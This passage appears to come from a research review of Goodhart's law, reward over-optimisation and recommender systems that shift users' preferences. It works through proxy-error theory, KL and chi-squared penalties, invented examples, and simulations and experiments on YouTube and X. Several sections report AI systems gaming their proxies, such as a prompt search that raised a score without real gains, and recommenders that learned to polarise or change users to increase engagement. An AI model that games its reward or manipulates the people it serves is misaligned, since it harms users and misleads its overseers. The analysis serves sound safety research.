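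Neth takes this as an argument against maximising proxies, because he thinks the condition is usually met. It also shows that predicting harm requires knowing a lot about the case. The result describes where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy might help for years before it does harm. For Nadia's service, the omitted features could be her skill and her ability to judge what she watches. Actual Balance holds if losing either one entirely would outweigh any amount of enjoyable video, which seems likely for her ability to judge.

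### Light and heavy tails

Optimising a proxy can give poor results even if the proxy omits nothing and its errors are random. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V, and examine what happens to V as the search selects for higher U. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A normal distribution has light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so an error ten times the usual size can be expected occasionally.

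Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares two kinds of error, each with variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution.

| Proxy score U | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
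| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With normal error, a quarter of every gain in the score is a gain in true value (V), however high the score. With heavy-tailed error, the proxy is a better guide to V at low scores, but beyond a score of about 3, a higher score predicts a lower V. An enormous normal error is so improbable that a score of 20 must come partly from V. An enormous heavy-tailed error is much more probable than an enormous V, so the error accounts for nearly all of such a score.

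Thomas and Kwa prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and V has sufficiently lighter tails, the expected V returns to its average as selection for a high score increases without limit. If the error's tails are lighter than an exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit. They call the first outcome catastrophic, though it only leaves V where it would have been without selection. As long as the error and V are independent, selecting for a high score can never make the expected V lower than a random choice would, so independent errors cannot explain how a service leaves Nadia worse off than if it had picked videos at random.

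The assumption that error is independent of V is also hard to relax safely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which V is normal with a variance of 1, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of V, and it measures the best options perfectly. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors, so expected V stops growing as selection gets stronger. (The paper puts the limit at 0. On its own assumptions the limit is 1, but the gains end either way.) If the error had the same variance at every level of V, expected V would keep growing.

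### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the new model for departing from the one they started with. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)],

where π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer x. Training then maximises E[U] − β·KL, with β setting the strength of the penalty. For a sense of scale, sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-scoring one corresponds to a KL of about 5.9. The penalty is supposed to keep the model among answers like those on which the reward model is accurate.

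Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL does not prevent this harm when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the old one, has an average score about 15 higher, with a KL of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the score still rises by about 15, but the KL falls to about 0.0003. V barely changes in either case. With normal error of variance 1, the same rise would need a KL of at least 15²/2 = 112.5.

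If error and value are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets V grow arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. If a model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13 and the reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

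A different penalty closes the gap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

In the example above, the first trick has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000 and the second about 100 million, so the penalty grows as the chosen answers become rarer. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, and they show that optimising with this penalty provably improves the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the reference policy. With each reward in units of its own standard deviation, the guarantee is

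true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1, while a proxy gain of 1 guarantees nothing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In every benchmark environment that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, penalties of this kind outperformed the usual ones, which compare action probabilities. However, a policy under such a penalty can't become much better than its reference policy at anything the reference almost never does.

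### The geometry of a proxy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain with geometry why V often rises before it falls. They describe a policy π by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The expected total reward is then a simple product,

J(π) = η · R,

where R lists the reward for each action in each state. The lists that policies can achieve fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid.

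Suppose the true reward points 40° away from the proxy. Inside the solid, the optimiser moves straight along the proxy's direction, and each unit of movement adds cos 40° ≈ 0.77 to the true reward. After five units it meets a face and has to slide along it at 60° to the proxy, so each unit now adds 0.5 to the proxy. If the true reward's direction is on the opposite side of the proxy's direction from the slide, the slide is at 60° + 40° = 100° to the true reward, and each unit lowers the true reward by 0.17. Four units of sliding then raise the proxy from 5 to 7 and lower the true reward from 3.8 to 3.1.

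It follows that if the designers know the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they should stop as soon as the direction of movement is 90° − θ or more from the proxy, because any further step might do harm. Here that means stopping at the face, since the slide is 60° from the proxy and the limit is 50°. This rule can also forfeit gains. If the true reward had been 40° from the proxy on the near side, the slide would have added 0.94 per unit.

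Karwowski and colleagues also estimated how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They generated small environments, such as grids and branching trees, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, and agents that looked only a short way ahead were less affected. These results come from random rewards in toy environments. Real proxies could do better, because designers choose them carefully, or worse, because designers' omissions are systematic. Still, the result counts against the belief that optimising an imperfect proxy always ends badly.

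### Over-optimisation curves

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in 2022 follows a simple formula. They plotted the score of the large reward model that stood in for human judges against d, the square root of the KL from the starting model. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that the smaller, proxy reward model scored highest, the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

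which peaks at d = α/2β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxy models and more training data made the fall gentler, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data.

Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce a fall, so Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, with the answers the reward model overrates most also tending to be worse. They allow that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

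Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. In their model the answers' true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons that people have made, K is the limit on KL, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. No method can then gain more than

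σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond a certain point, extra pressure brings no further gain because the data are not enough to show which of the remaining answers is better. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.2, and K is worth raising only to about 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling to about 4.7. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it can explain why gains stop but not why they reverse.

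Recent papers disagree about whether optimising a proxy must eventually make results worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among sampled answers, citing a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues. It also reports over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says the same analysis allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The second reading must be right about proxies in general. A reward model that adds 5 to every answer's true reward scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of selection by its scores will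 do harm.

A proxy can also rise without any change in V. *Optimizing the Score* describes an automated search for better prompts. One change during the search raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to copy the vocabulary of those explanations, but it was no more precise at finding defects.

### Declining to search

All these results describe a search that accepts whatever scores highest, but a system need not choose its actions that way. A man who wants his brother to be happy surely has an imperfect idea of what his brother wants. If every imperfection became disastrous under enough pressure, becoming far more intelligent would lead him to ruin his brother's life. It seems more plausible that the argument from imperfection is wrong. The man knows that if he scored a trillion plans and took the winner, he would probably pick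 one he had overrated, so he doesn't choose that way. A trained system that cared about people might likewise have no wish to look for plans that exploit its own mistakes.

One answer is that natural selection shaped care for relatives over many generations, and a machine has no such history. This explains where the care came from, but not why it survives despite being imperfect, which should be impossible if the argument from imperfection is right. Another answer is that people do not search hard enough to find the disastrous plans. That may be so, but anyone who gives this answer accepts that intelligence and hard search are different things.

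The argument is weaker when applied to a service like Nadia's, because it concerns how a system uses its own evaluations, and ratings and clicks come from other people. The training process compares versions of the service by the clicks they get and keeps the ones that get more, regardless of what any version aims to do. The man's restraint protects his brother only because he already cares about him, and whether training on clicks produces such care is the point in dispute.

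### What manipulation does to the assumptions

The reassuring results assume that errors are independent of value, light-tailed or bounded, and rare under the reference model. Each assumption is doubtful when the errors come from persuading the evaluator.

Independence is the condition least likely to hold, because persuasion and substance compete for effort. Suppose the service can spend ten hours on a video. An hour of teaching adds 1 to both V and U, while an hour spent on charm and false promises adds 3 to U and nothing to V. An even split gives a V of 5 and a U of 20. Spending all ten hours on charm and false promises gives the highest possible U, 30, but a V of 0. The error is now largest where V is lowest, so pressure can push V below its starting point, which never happens when the error is independent. Some tricks come closer to independence, such as a confusing rating button that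 people press by mistake, which could appear below a good lesson as easily as a bad one.

A thumbs-up rating has a maximum, so its errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed. But when honest and dishonest lessons both earn that maximum, searching harder for approval cannot distinguish them. A reward model fitted to choices between two answers has no fixed maximum, and its highest scores may go to answers unlike any that people have judged.

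Penalties work best against manipulation that the starting model rarely produces. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8. If the starting model flattered people in 10% of its answers and the new model does so in 90%, the KL divergence is only 1.8 and the chi-squared divergence about 7. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, so either penalty may be small for this common form of manipulation.

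The safeguards also need independent evidence about V. Laidlaw and colleagues' method requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and Karwowski and colleagues' method requires the angle between them. If designers estimate either one from the ratings of people whom the system has already fooled, they will overestimate the proxy. Neth considers a simpler policy of stopping whenever things start to get worse, but concedes that the decline is hard to detect when the important features are hard to measure or the damage is delayed. If the company relied on Nadia's own opinion of the service, the stunts might never give it a reason to stop.

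## Can the drift occur without any error in the proxy?

If errors in the proxy cause all of the drift toward easy targets, a perfectly accurate proxy should stop it. Real services rarely allow us to test this in isolation, because most have both inaccurate proxies and changeable users. The worked example below varies the two separately. Its numbers are invented, so it can show whether drift is possible without proxy error, but not how often it happens.

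### Ten recommendations

A service makes ten recommendations to a user, Omar. He values each documentary at 6 and each piece of outrage content, such as a furious political rant, at 2. In some versions of the example, the service can use one step to change what he values. That step scores 0, and afterwards he values outrage at 9 and documentaries at 3. The service always follows the plan with the highest total score.

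Suppose first that the score matches Omar's satisfaction exactly and that nothing can change his tastes. Ten documentaries score 60 and ten rants score 20, so the service shows documentaries.

Now suppose Omar still cannot change, but the score counts each rant as 8, perhaps because he clicks on rants he does not enjoy. Ten rants score 80, so the service shows rants, although they are worth only 20 to him.

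Next, suppose that the score is accurate again, meaning that at each step it equals the satisfaction Omar gets at that step, but the service can change his preferences. Changing them and then showing nine rants scores 0 + 9 × 9 = 81, against 60 for documentaries, so the service changes them. By his original preferences, the nine rants are worth 2 each, or 18 in total.

Finally, suppose both faults are present, and the score counts a rant as 8 before the change and 10 after it. Changing Omar scores 9 × 10 = 90. Showing him rants without changing him scores 80, so the service changes him in this case too.

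| Score | Can Omar change? | What the service does | Total score | His satisfaction at the time | Value by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No | Shows documentaries | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Overrates outrage | No | Shows outrage | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Accurate | Yes | Changes him, then shows outrage | 81 | 81 | 18 |
| Overrates outrage | Yes | Changes him, then shows outrage | 90 | 81 | 18 |

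### Mismeasurement and influence

When the score overrates outrage and Omar's preferences cannot change, optimising the score still produces a Goodhart failure. The service raises its score from 60 to 80 but lowers the true value from 60 to 20.

When the score is accurate and Omar can change, his preferences shift, but the score still measures his current satisfaction correctly. He really is more satisfied than he would have been with documentaries. The problem, if there is one, is that the service has made him easier for it to satisfy.

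Carroll and colleagues give an example in the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found this horrifying.

They also prove that such results do not depend on specially chosen numbers. In their theorem, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and a system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the highest average reward per step achievable after the change is greater than the highest achievable without it, then over enough steps every plan that maximises real-time reward will change her. For Omar, these averages are 9 after the change and 6 without it. The condition does not require any error in the reward.

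Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish learning from steering in a way that makes the source of the gain clear. A firm that learns finds the model that best fits people as they are, while a firm that steers also moves people towards data it prefers. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss, or error, of a model θ on people as they behave when the firm uses model φ. The loss after the firm switches to θ is then

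R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The firm can reduce the first term on the right by learning from its existing data. The term in brackets is the effect of people's response to the new model.

The same division works for Omar, with value in place of loss. Changing him and showing nine rants is worth 18 to Omar as he is, and the change adds 63, for a total of 81. Ten documentaries are worth 60 and don't change him, so nothing is added. A service that treats Omar as fixed compares 18 with 60 and shows documentaries. A service that tries out whole plans on users like Omar and keeps the one with the best result compares 81 with 60, so it changes him and shows rants.

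Hardt and colleagues prove that the firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's available actions could cause. If it is close to zero, the firm can gain little more by steering than by learning alone. This supports treating changeability as a separate cause, since reducing it removes the gain even if the score stays the same.

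Their main example also shows that a firm can try to make its predictions more accurate by changing people's behaviour. A video platform that wants to predict what viewers will watch can build a better model, or it can steer viewers towards habits that are easier to predict. If the platform judges the model only by its errors after release, it will count both methods as improvements.

### Which preferences count as V

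The case in which an accurate score leads the service to change Omar can still be explained as proxy error. If V is defined by his original preferences, the final score is 81 and the true value is 18. That gap of 63 is wider than the gap of 60 in the case where the score overrates outrage and he cannot change. On this definition, both cases are Goodhart failures.

If V means what Omar wants at each step, the score and the true value are both 81 and there is no Goodhart failure. If V means what he would want after the change, documentaries are worth only 30, and a service that doesn't change him fails him, rather than one that does. The dispute is therefore partly about what V means.

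Judging by the original preferences also counts welcome changes as failures. The totals could be the same if Omar had started out preferring rants, and a dull but useful introduction to history had led him to prefer documentaries. As with Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise, the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

A similar choice arises for those who attribute the drift to control over the learning process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender that changes its users is not tampering with its reward function. They model the reward function as a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and the user as part of the environment. Changing the user therefore alters how the environment responds to later recommendations, which they call "transition tampering".

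A learning process is riggable if the system's actions shift the goal it expects to learn. If the service's goal is to maximise Omar's satisfaction at each step, that goal is fixed and there is no riggable learning process. If its goal is to provide whichever kind of video Omar prefers, the process is riggable, because changing Omar also changes what the service will conclude he prefers. The service behaves the same way under both descriptions, so an account based on control has to cover control over the person as well as over what the system learns about him.

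### Whether better measurement would be enough

Choosing a definition of V leaves open whether better measurement alone would remove the incentive to change people. In this example, measuring current satisfaction more accurately strengthens that incentive. When the score overrates outrage, the service gains only 10 points by changing Omar, because it can already score 80 without doing so. Correcting the score fully raises the gain from 10 to 21, while correcting only half of each error, so that a rant counts as 5 before the change and 9.5 after it, raises the gain from 10 to 25.5.

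With other numbers, an accurate score would prevent the change. Suppose that Omar, once changed, values rants at 6 but the score counts them as 9. The predicted total from changing him is still 81, but an accurate score would give only 54, so with that score the service would show documentaries instead. With ten steps and an accurate score, changing him is worthwhile only if he then values the best available video at more than about 6.7. In practice, the benefit of better measurement depends on how many harmful changes are worthwhile to the service only because of errors in the score.

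One could reply that satisfaction at each step was the wrong thing to measure, because Omar might object strongly to the change and a complete score would include that objection. If the changing step scored −22 instead of 0, the plan would total 59 and the service would choose documentaries. That penalty is large enough for ten steps but, as with Bob, it would have to grow with the number of steps.

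*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses the same kind of repair with a simpler example. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent does best by barging the person into a river and taking the short path. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty for barging would work here.

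Farquhar and colleagues doubt that designers can write such penalties for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy for an agent to damage by deliberately influencing them. A user's preferences are an example, because designers would have to write down which preferences are desirable. They instead train the agent to ignore any reward it would gain through the delicate part. For Omar, this could mean valuing every plan as if his preferences had stayed the same. Changing him would then score 18, and documentaries would score higher, at 60.

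This removes the incentive without making the measurement of Omar's current satisfaction any more accurate, which suggests that influence is a separate problem. The defender can say that 18 is a more accurate measurement of what matters, which is value by Omar's original preferences. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, but the defender's requires a decision about which preferences matter, and we can't make that decision from data about Omar's enjoyment alone. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of people's reward functions and how those functions change, and still find no neat answer to which ones a system should satisfy.

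### An experiment to separate the views

An experiment could vary the score's accuracy and the users' changeability independently. Researchers would train the same recommender for the same number of steps on many groups of simulated users. Across the groups, the score's errors would range from zero to the full errors in the example, and the chance that an attempt to change a user succeeds would range from zero to one. They would record each system's score, its users' satisfaction at each step, the value measured by the users' original preferences, and how far those preferences moved.

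Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Researchers could therefore use that world as a control, training each system once with the effect on preferences and once without it, then comparing the policies. The test would also detect welcome influence, so a difference between the policies would not be enough to show that the influence was bad.

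The experiment would need a second control group, which receives random recommendations, to measure how much preferences change without any attempt to change them. In a recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Removing the system's incentive to change preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it.

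Repeated retraining can also change people without any plan to do so. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes conditions under which a model repeatedly refitted to people's latest behaviour settles at a stable point, where it is the best fit to the behaviour it produces. Suppose Omar's taste for outrage would be 2 without the service, and each point in the service's estimate of his taste raises it by half a point, because the service shows him more rants. An estimate of 2 raises his taste to 3, an estimate of 3 raises it to 3.5, and the process settles at 4. The estimate is then correct, but his taste is twice what it would have been without the service.

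If errors in the proxy are the only cause, systems with accurate scores should not spend steps on changing users, however changeable those users are. If control is a separate cause, they should do so whenever success is likely enough. With Omar's values and an accurate score, one attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 22%. Someone who thinks harm arises only under certain conditions would expect such a threshold and would want to know whether real services are above or below it.

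The most informative comparison would set the success rate at one in three. With an accurate score, an attempt to change Omar has an expected total of 63, against 60 for showing him documentaries, so the service should try. With a score that overrates outrage, an attempt has an expected total of 78, against 80 for showing him rants straight away, so the service should not try. Correcting the score would then cause the service to try to change him. This happens because the invented error is larger before his preferences change than after, so researchers should also test other patterns of error.

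The experiment could not refute the view that there is no fixed target, because that view concerns how to judge the results. When Omar cannot change, the service's result is 60 by either measure. When he can change and the score is accurate, the result rises to 81 if researchers count his satisfaction at the time but falls to 18 if they count his original preferences, so they should report both.

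With invented values, the experiment would mainly test whether a learning algorithm finds a plan that we can already calculate to be best. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that researchers still begin with simulations because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing their real preferences, which can't be done with people. The paper also acknowledges that its simulation was set up so that a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, which not every real setting would encourage. For real data, it proposes learning from users' behaviour how their preferences change, and checking the model by how well it predicts what they do next.

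A trial with consenting users could go somewhat further. Researchers cannot make a person's tastes unchangeable, but they can limit how many of her recommendations come from the service. They can vary the proxy's accuracy by training some versions on clicks and others on ratings that users give the next day. Before and after the trial, every user could rate the same videos, chosen by someone outside the service, and say which changes in her own tastes she would welcome.

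## Evidence from recommender systems

Omar's numbers show that a service could gain by changing its users, but not whether any real service does this. Stuart Russell claimed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that real services were already doing so. He argued that a system trained to maximise clicks does best by making its users more predictable, because it can then show them items they are almost certain to click. In his view, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system pushes users towards the extremes. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*.

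Russell supports this claim with reasoning about incentives, not with measurements of users. The reasoning is not conclusive, because changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, while showing her what she already likes is rewarded immediately. A system may therefore gain so little from changing people that it never learns to do so. Some users who seem to have changed may also have just discovered something they like. A user who finds a new channel and watches everything on it has become more predictable, but she may have wanted something like it all along.

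The claim that recommender systems manipulate users has three parts, each needing different evidence: recommendations can change people, a system trained on engagement has an incentive to change them, and systems already in use have learned to do so. In the abstract of his talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) treats the incentive as established in theory but leaves open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems respond to the incentive.

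### A simulation in which tastes follow the feed

Russell, Micah Carroll and two colleagues had already simulated the incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user's preference u is a direction on a circle, and so is each item x. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the item matches her preference exactly and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step, the recommender offers a selection s, and the user picks item x with a probability proportional to

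P(s = x) × exp(β xᵀu).

P(s = x) is the item's share of the selection, and β measures how consistently she picks what she likes.

The model represents Russell's idea about predictability with β, which is higher for users who choose less randomly. It has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Offered an even mix of all items, a user at 80° would pick items worth 0.45 on average, and a user at 270° would pick items worth 0.86. A recommender therefore scores higher with users at 270° simply because their choices are more predictable.

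Preferences move because people adapt to what they expect to see. After each selection, a user expects later selections to resemble the most common items in it, and her preferences tend to move towards ones that those items would satisfy. All users' preferences start near 130°, which is much closer to 80° than to 270°.

To judge how far a recommender had shifted users' preferences, the researchers needed to know how those preferences would have developed without it. The ideal baseline was users who could see and absorb all the available content. The researchers approximated this with a recommender that selects content at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Under random selection, users' preferences mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole run drove them towards 270°.

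The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial or natural preferences. With their choice of distance and equal weights, this amounts to maximising

Σ_t E[x_tᵀu_t + x_tᵀu_0 + x_tᵀu_t^rnd],

where u_t is the user's current preference, u_0 is her initial one, and u_t^rnd is the one she would have had under random selections. Each item she picks therefore counts three times, once by each preference. The researchers also trained short-sighted versions, which considered only the next step.

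| Recommender | Score by the preferences it produced | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scores best by the preferences it produced, but worst by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed without it. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone at 130° and −0.98 to someone at 80°, so serving its converted users better meant doing worse by the other two measures. Its reward measured their engagement correctly at every step. An accurate score also led the service to change Omar, but here a learning algorithm found the strategy by trial and error.

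The short-sighted recommender without a penalty pushed users in the same direction, though much less, so shortening the planning horizon (the number of future steps a system takes into account) reduced the drift but did not stop it. This recommender ignored all later steps and so had no incentive to change users, but its selections still shaped what they expected and therefore what they came to want.

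As expected, the penalty improved the scores by initial and natural preferences, because the system was maximising those scores. The drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. The researchers call it slight, but it is about 30%, which many companies would not accept. The loss is only about 8% compared with the ordinary short-sighted recommender. The penalty also counts welcome changes against the system, much like the limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran proposed.

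### Predicting the shift before release

No company can observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers tested whether a neural network could infer them from behaviour. They trained it on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories, using only the selections and the users' choices, which a real company would also have. The network estimates a user's next preference, and the formula for choices converts that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick. Training improves the preference estimates indirectly, by making the predictions match the simulated users' choices.

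To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it make a selection, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added both to the user's history and repeated the process. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It needed a formula for how people choose, but a moderately wrong formula did little damage.

The network's forecasts were less reliable for the long-term recommender without a penalty, which was the one that most needed checking. The network predicted that it would score 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The network still ranked this recommender below the penalised one, so a company could have used the forecasts to choose between them, but would have badly underestimated how far the worse one shifted its users' preferences.

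The researchers also trained a penalised recommender entirely on users simulated by the network, then tested it under the true rules. It scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures, close to the version trained on the true users. This is encouraging, but half of the network's training data came from a recommender that chose its selections at random, and half from one that usually offered an even mix of everything. Records from a real service may be much less varied, and real preferences also depend on beliefs and events that the simulation left out.

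### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a more recognisable form of manipulation. Their recommender showed a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's probability of clicking depended on the source. A "strong left" user started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on her own side's articles later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

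They trained the recommender with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Armstrong and colleagues used, on five users ranging from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had by then come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategy on users who were not in its training.

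An illustrative calculation shows how this can increase clicks. If the strong left user's preferences stayed the same, she would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. Suppose instead that the first eight articles were right-wing, and that they were enough to raise her probability of clicking on a left-wing article to the maximum. She would then click on an average of 0.8 of those eight and 16.5 of the 22 left-wing articles that followed, for a total of 17.3.

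The recommender did not shift the centrist user's preferences, because no article in the simulation could make him more likely to click. At the start, he had a 0.4 probability of clicking on centrist articles, which made him no harder to please than the strong partisans. This result differs from Russell's account, in which extreme users are more predictable, so a system has an incentive to make moderates extreme. The simulated system made partisans more partisan because it could change their preferences.

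Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that made random recommendations for the first third of the run and then kept to whichever source had received the most clicks. This rule earned a similar reward without any strategy for changing users, although its random recommendations would have polarised some of them by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to manipulation even though a safer policy would have done about as well. But the similar reward also suggests that manipulation had only a small advantage, which would be much harder to learn from the noisy behaviour of real users. Basic Q-learning is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, but the versions used on large services are not.

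The result also depends on the assumption that people become more partisan when they see the other side's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this from a field experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), but experiments have had conflicting results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which exposure to opposing content increased polarisation and another in which it reduced it. If seeing opposing views made people less partisan, the same recommender would have no incentive to show them articles they disliked.

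In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied deliberate misuse by rewarding simulated recommenders specifically for shifting political beliefs. He did not claim that companies were doing this, or even that current methods would allow it. Russell claims that recommenders can shift beliefs even when a company rewards them only for clicks.

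### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Experiments can measure how people respond to recommendations, which simulations have to assume. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that imitated YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design of three of these experiments, which had 7,851 participants.

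Participants answered questions about their political views and returned a week later to watch videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After the first video, they chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube but changed how many recommendations took each side. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others, half took each side.

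The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but hardly changed their opinions. The researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so the lack of a large effect is not simply due to a weak slant. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. Liu and colleagues accept that months of viewing, or shorter exposure among especially susceptible people, might have a greater effect. They also warn that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

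Audits of YouTube instead examine which videos its algorithm recommends. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues (2022) used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the algorithm directed right-wing users to extreme content. In a later audit, bots first copied the viewing histories of real people, then some continued copying them while others followed the algorithm's recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

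These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm pulls everyone towards the extremes, at least since the company changed it in 2019. They are weaker evidence about preference shifts, because bots have no preferences to change. If the algorithm had influenced the people whose histories the bots copied, the audit would have counted its effect as their own choice.

### Altered feeds on X

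Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found clearer effects. In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for seven days. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

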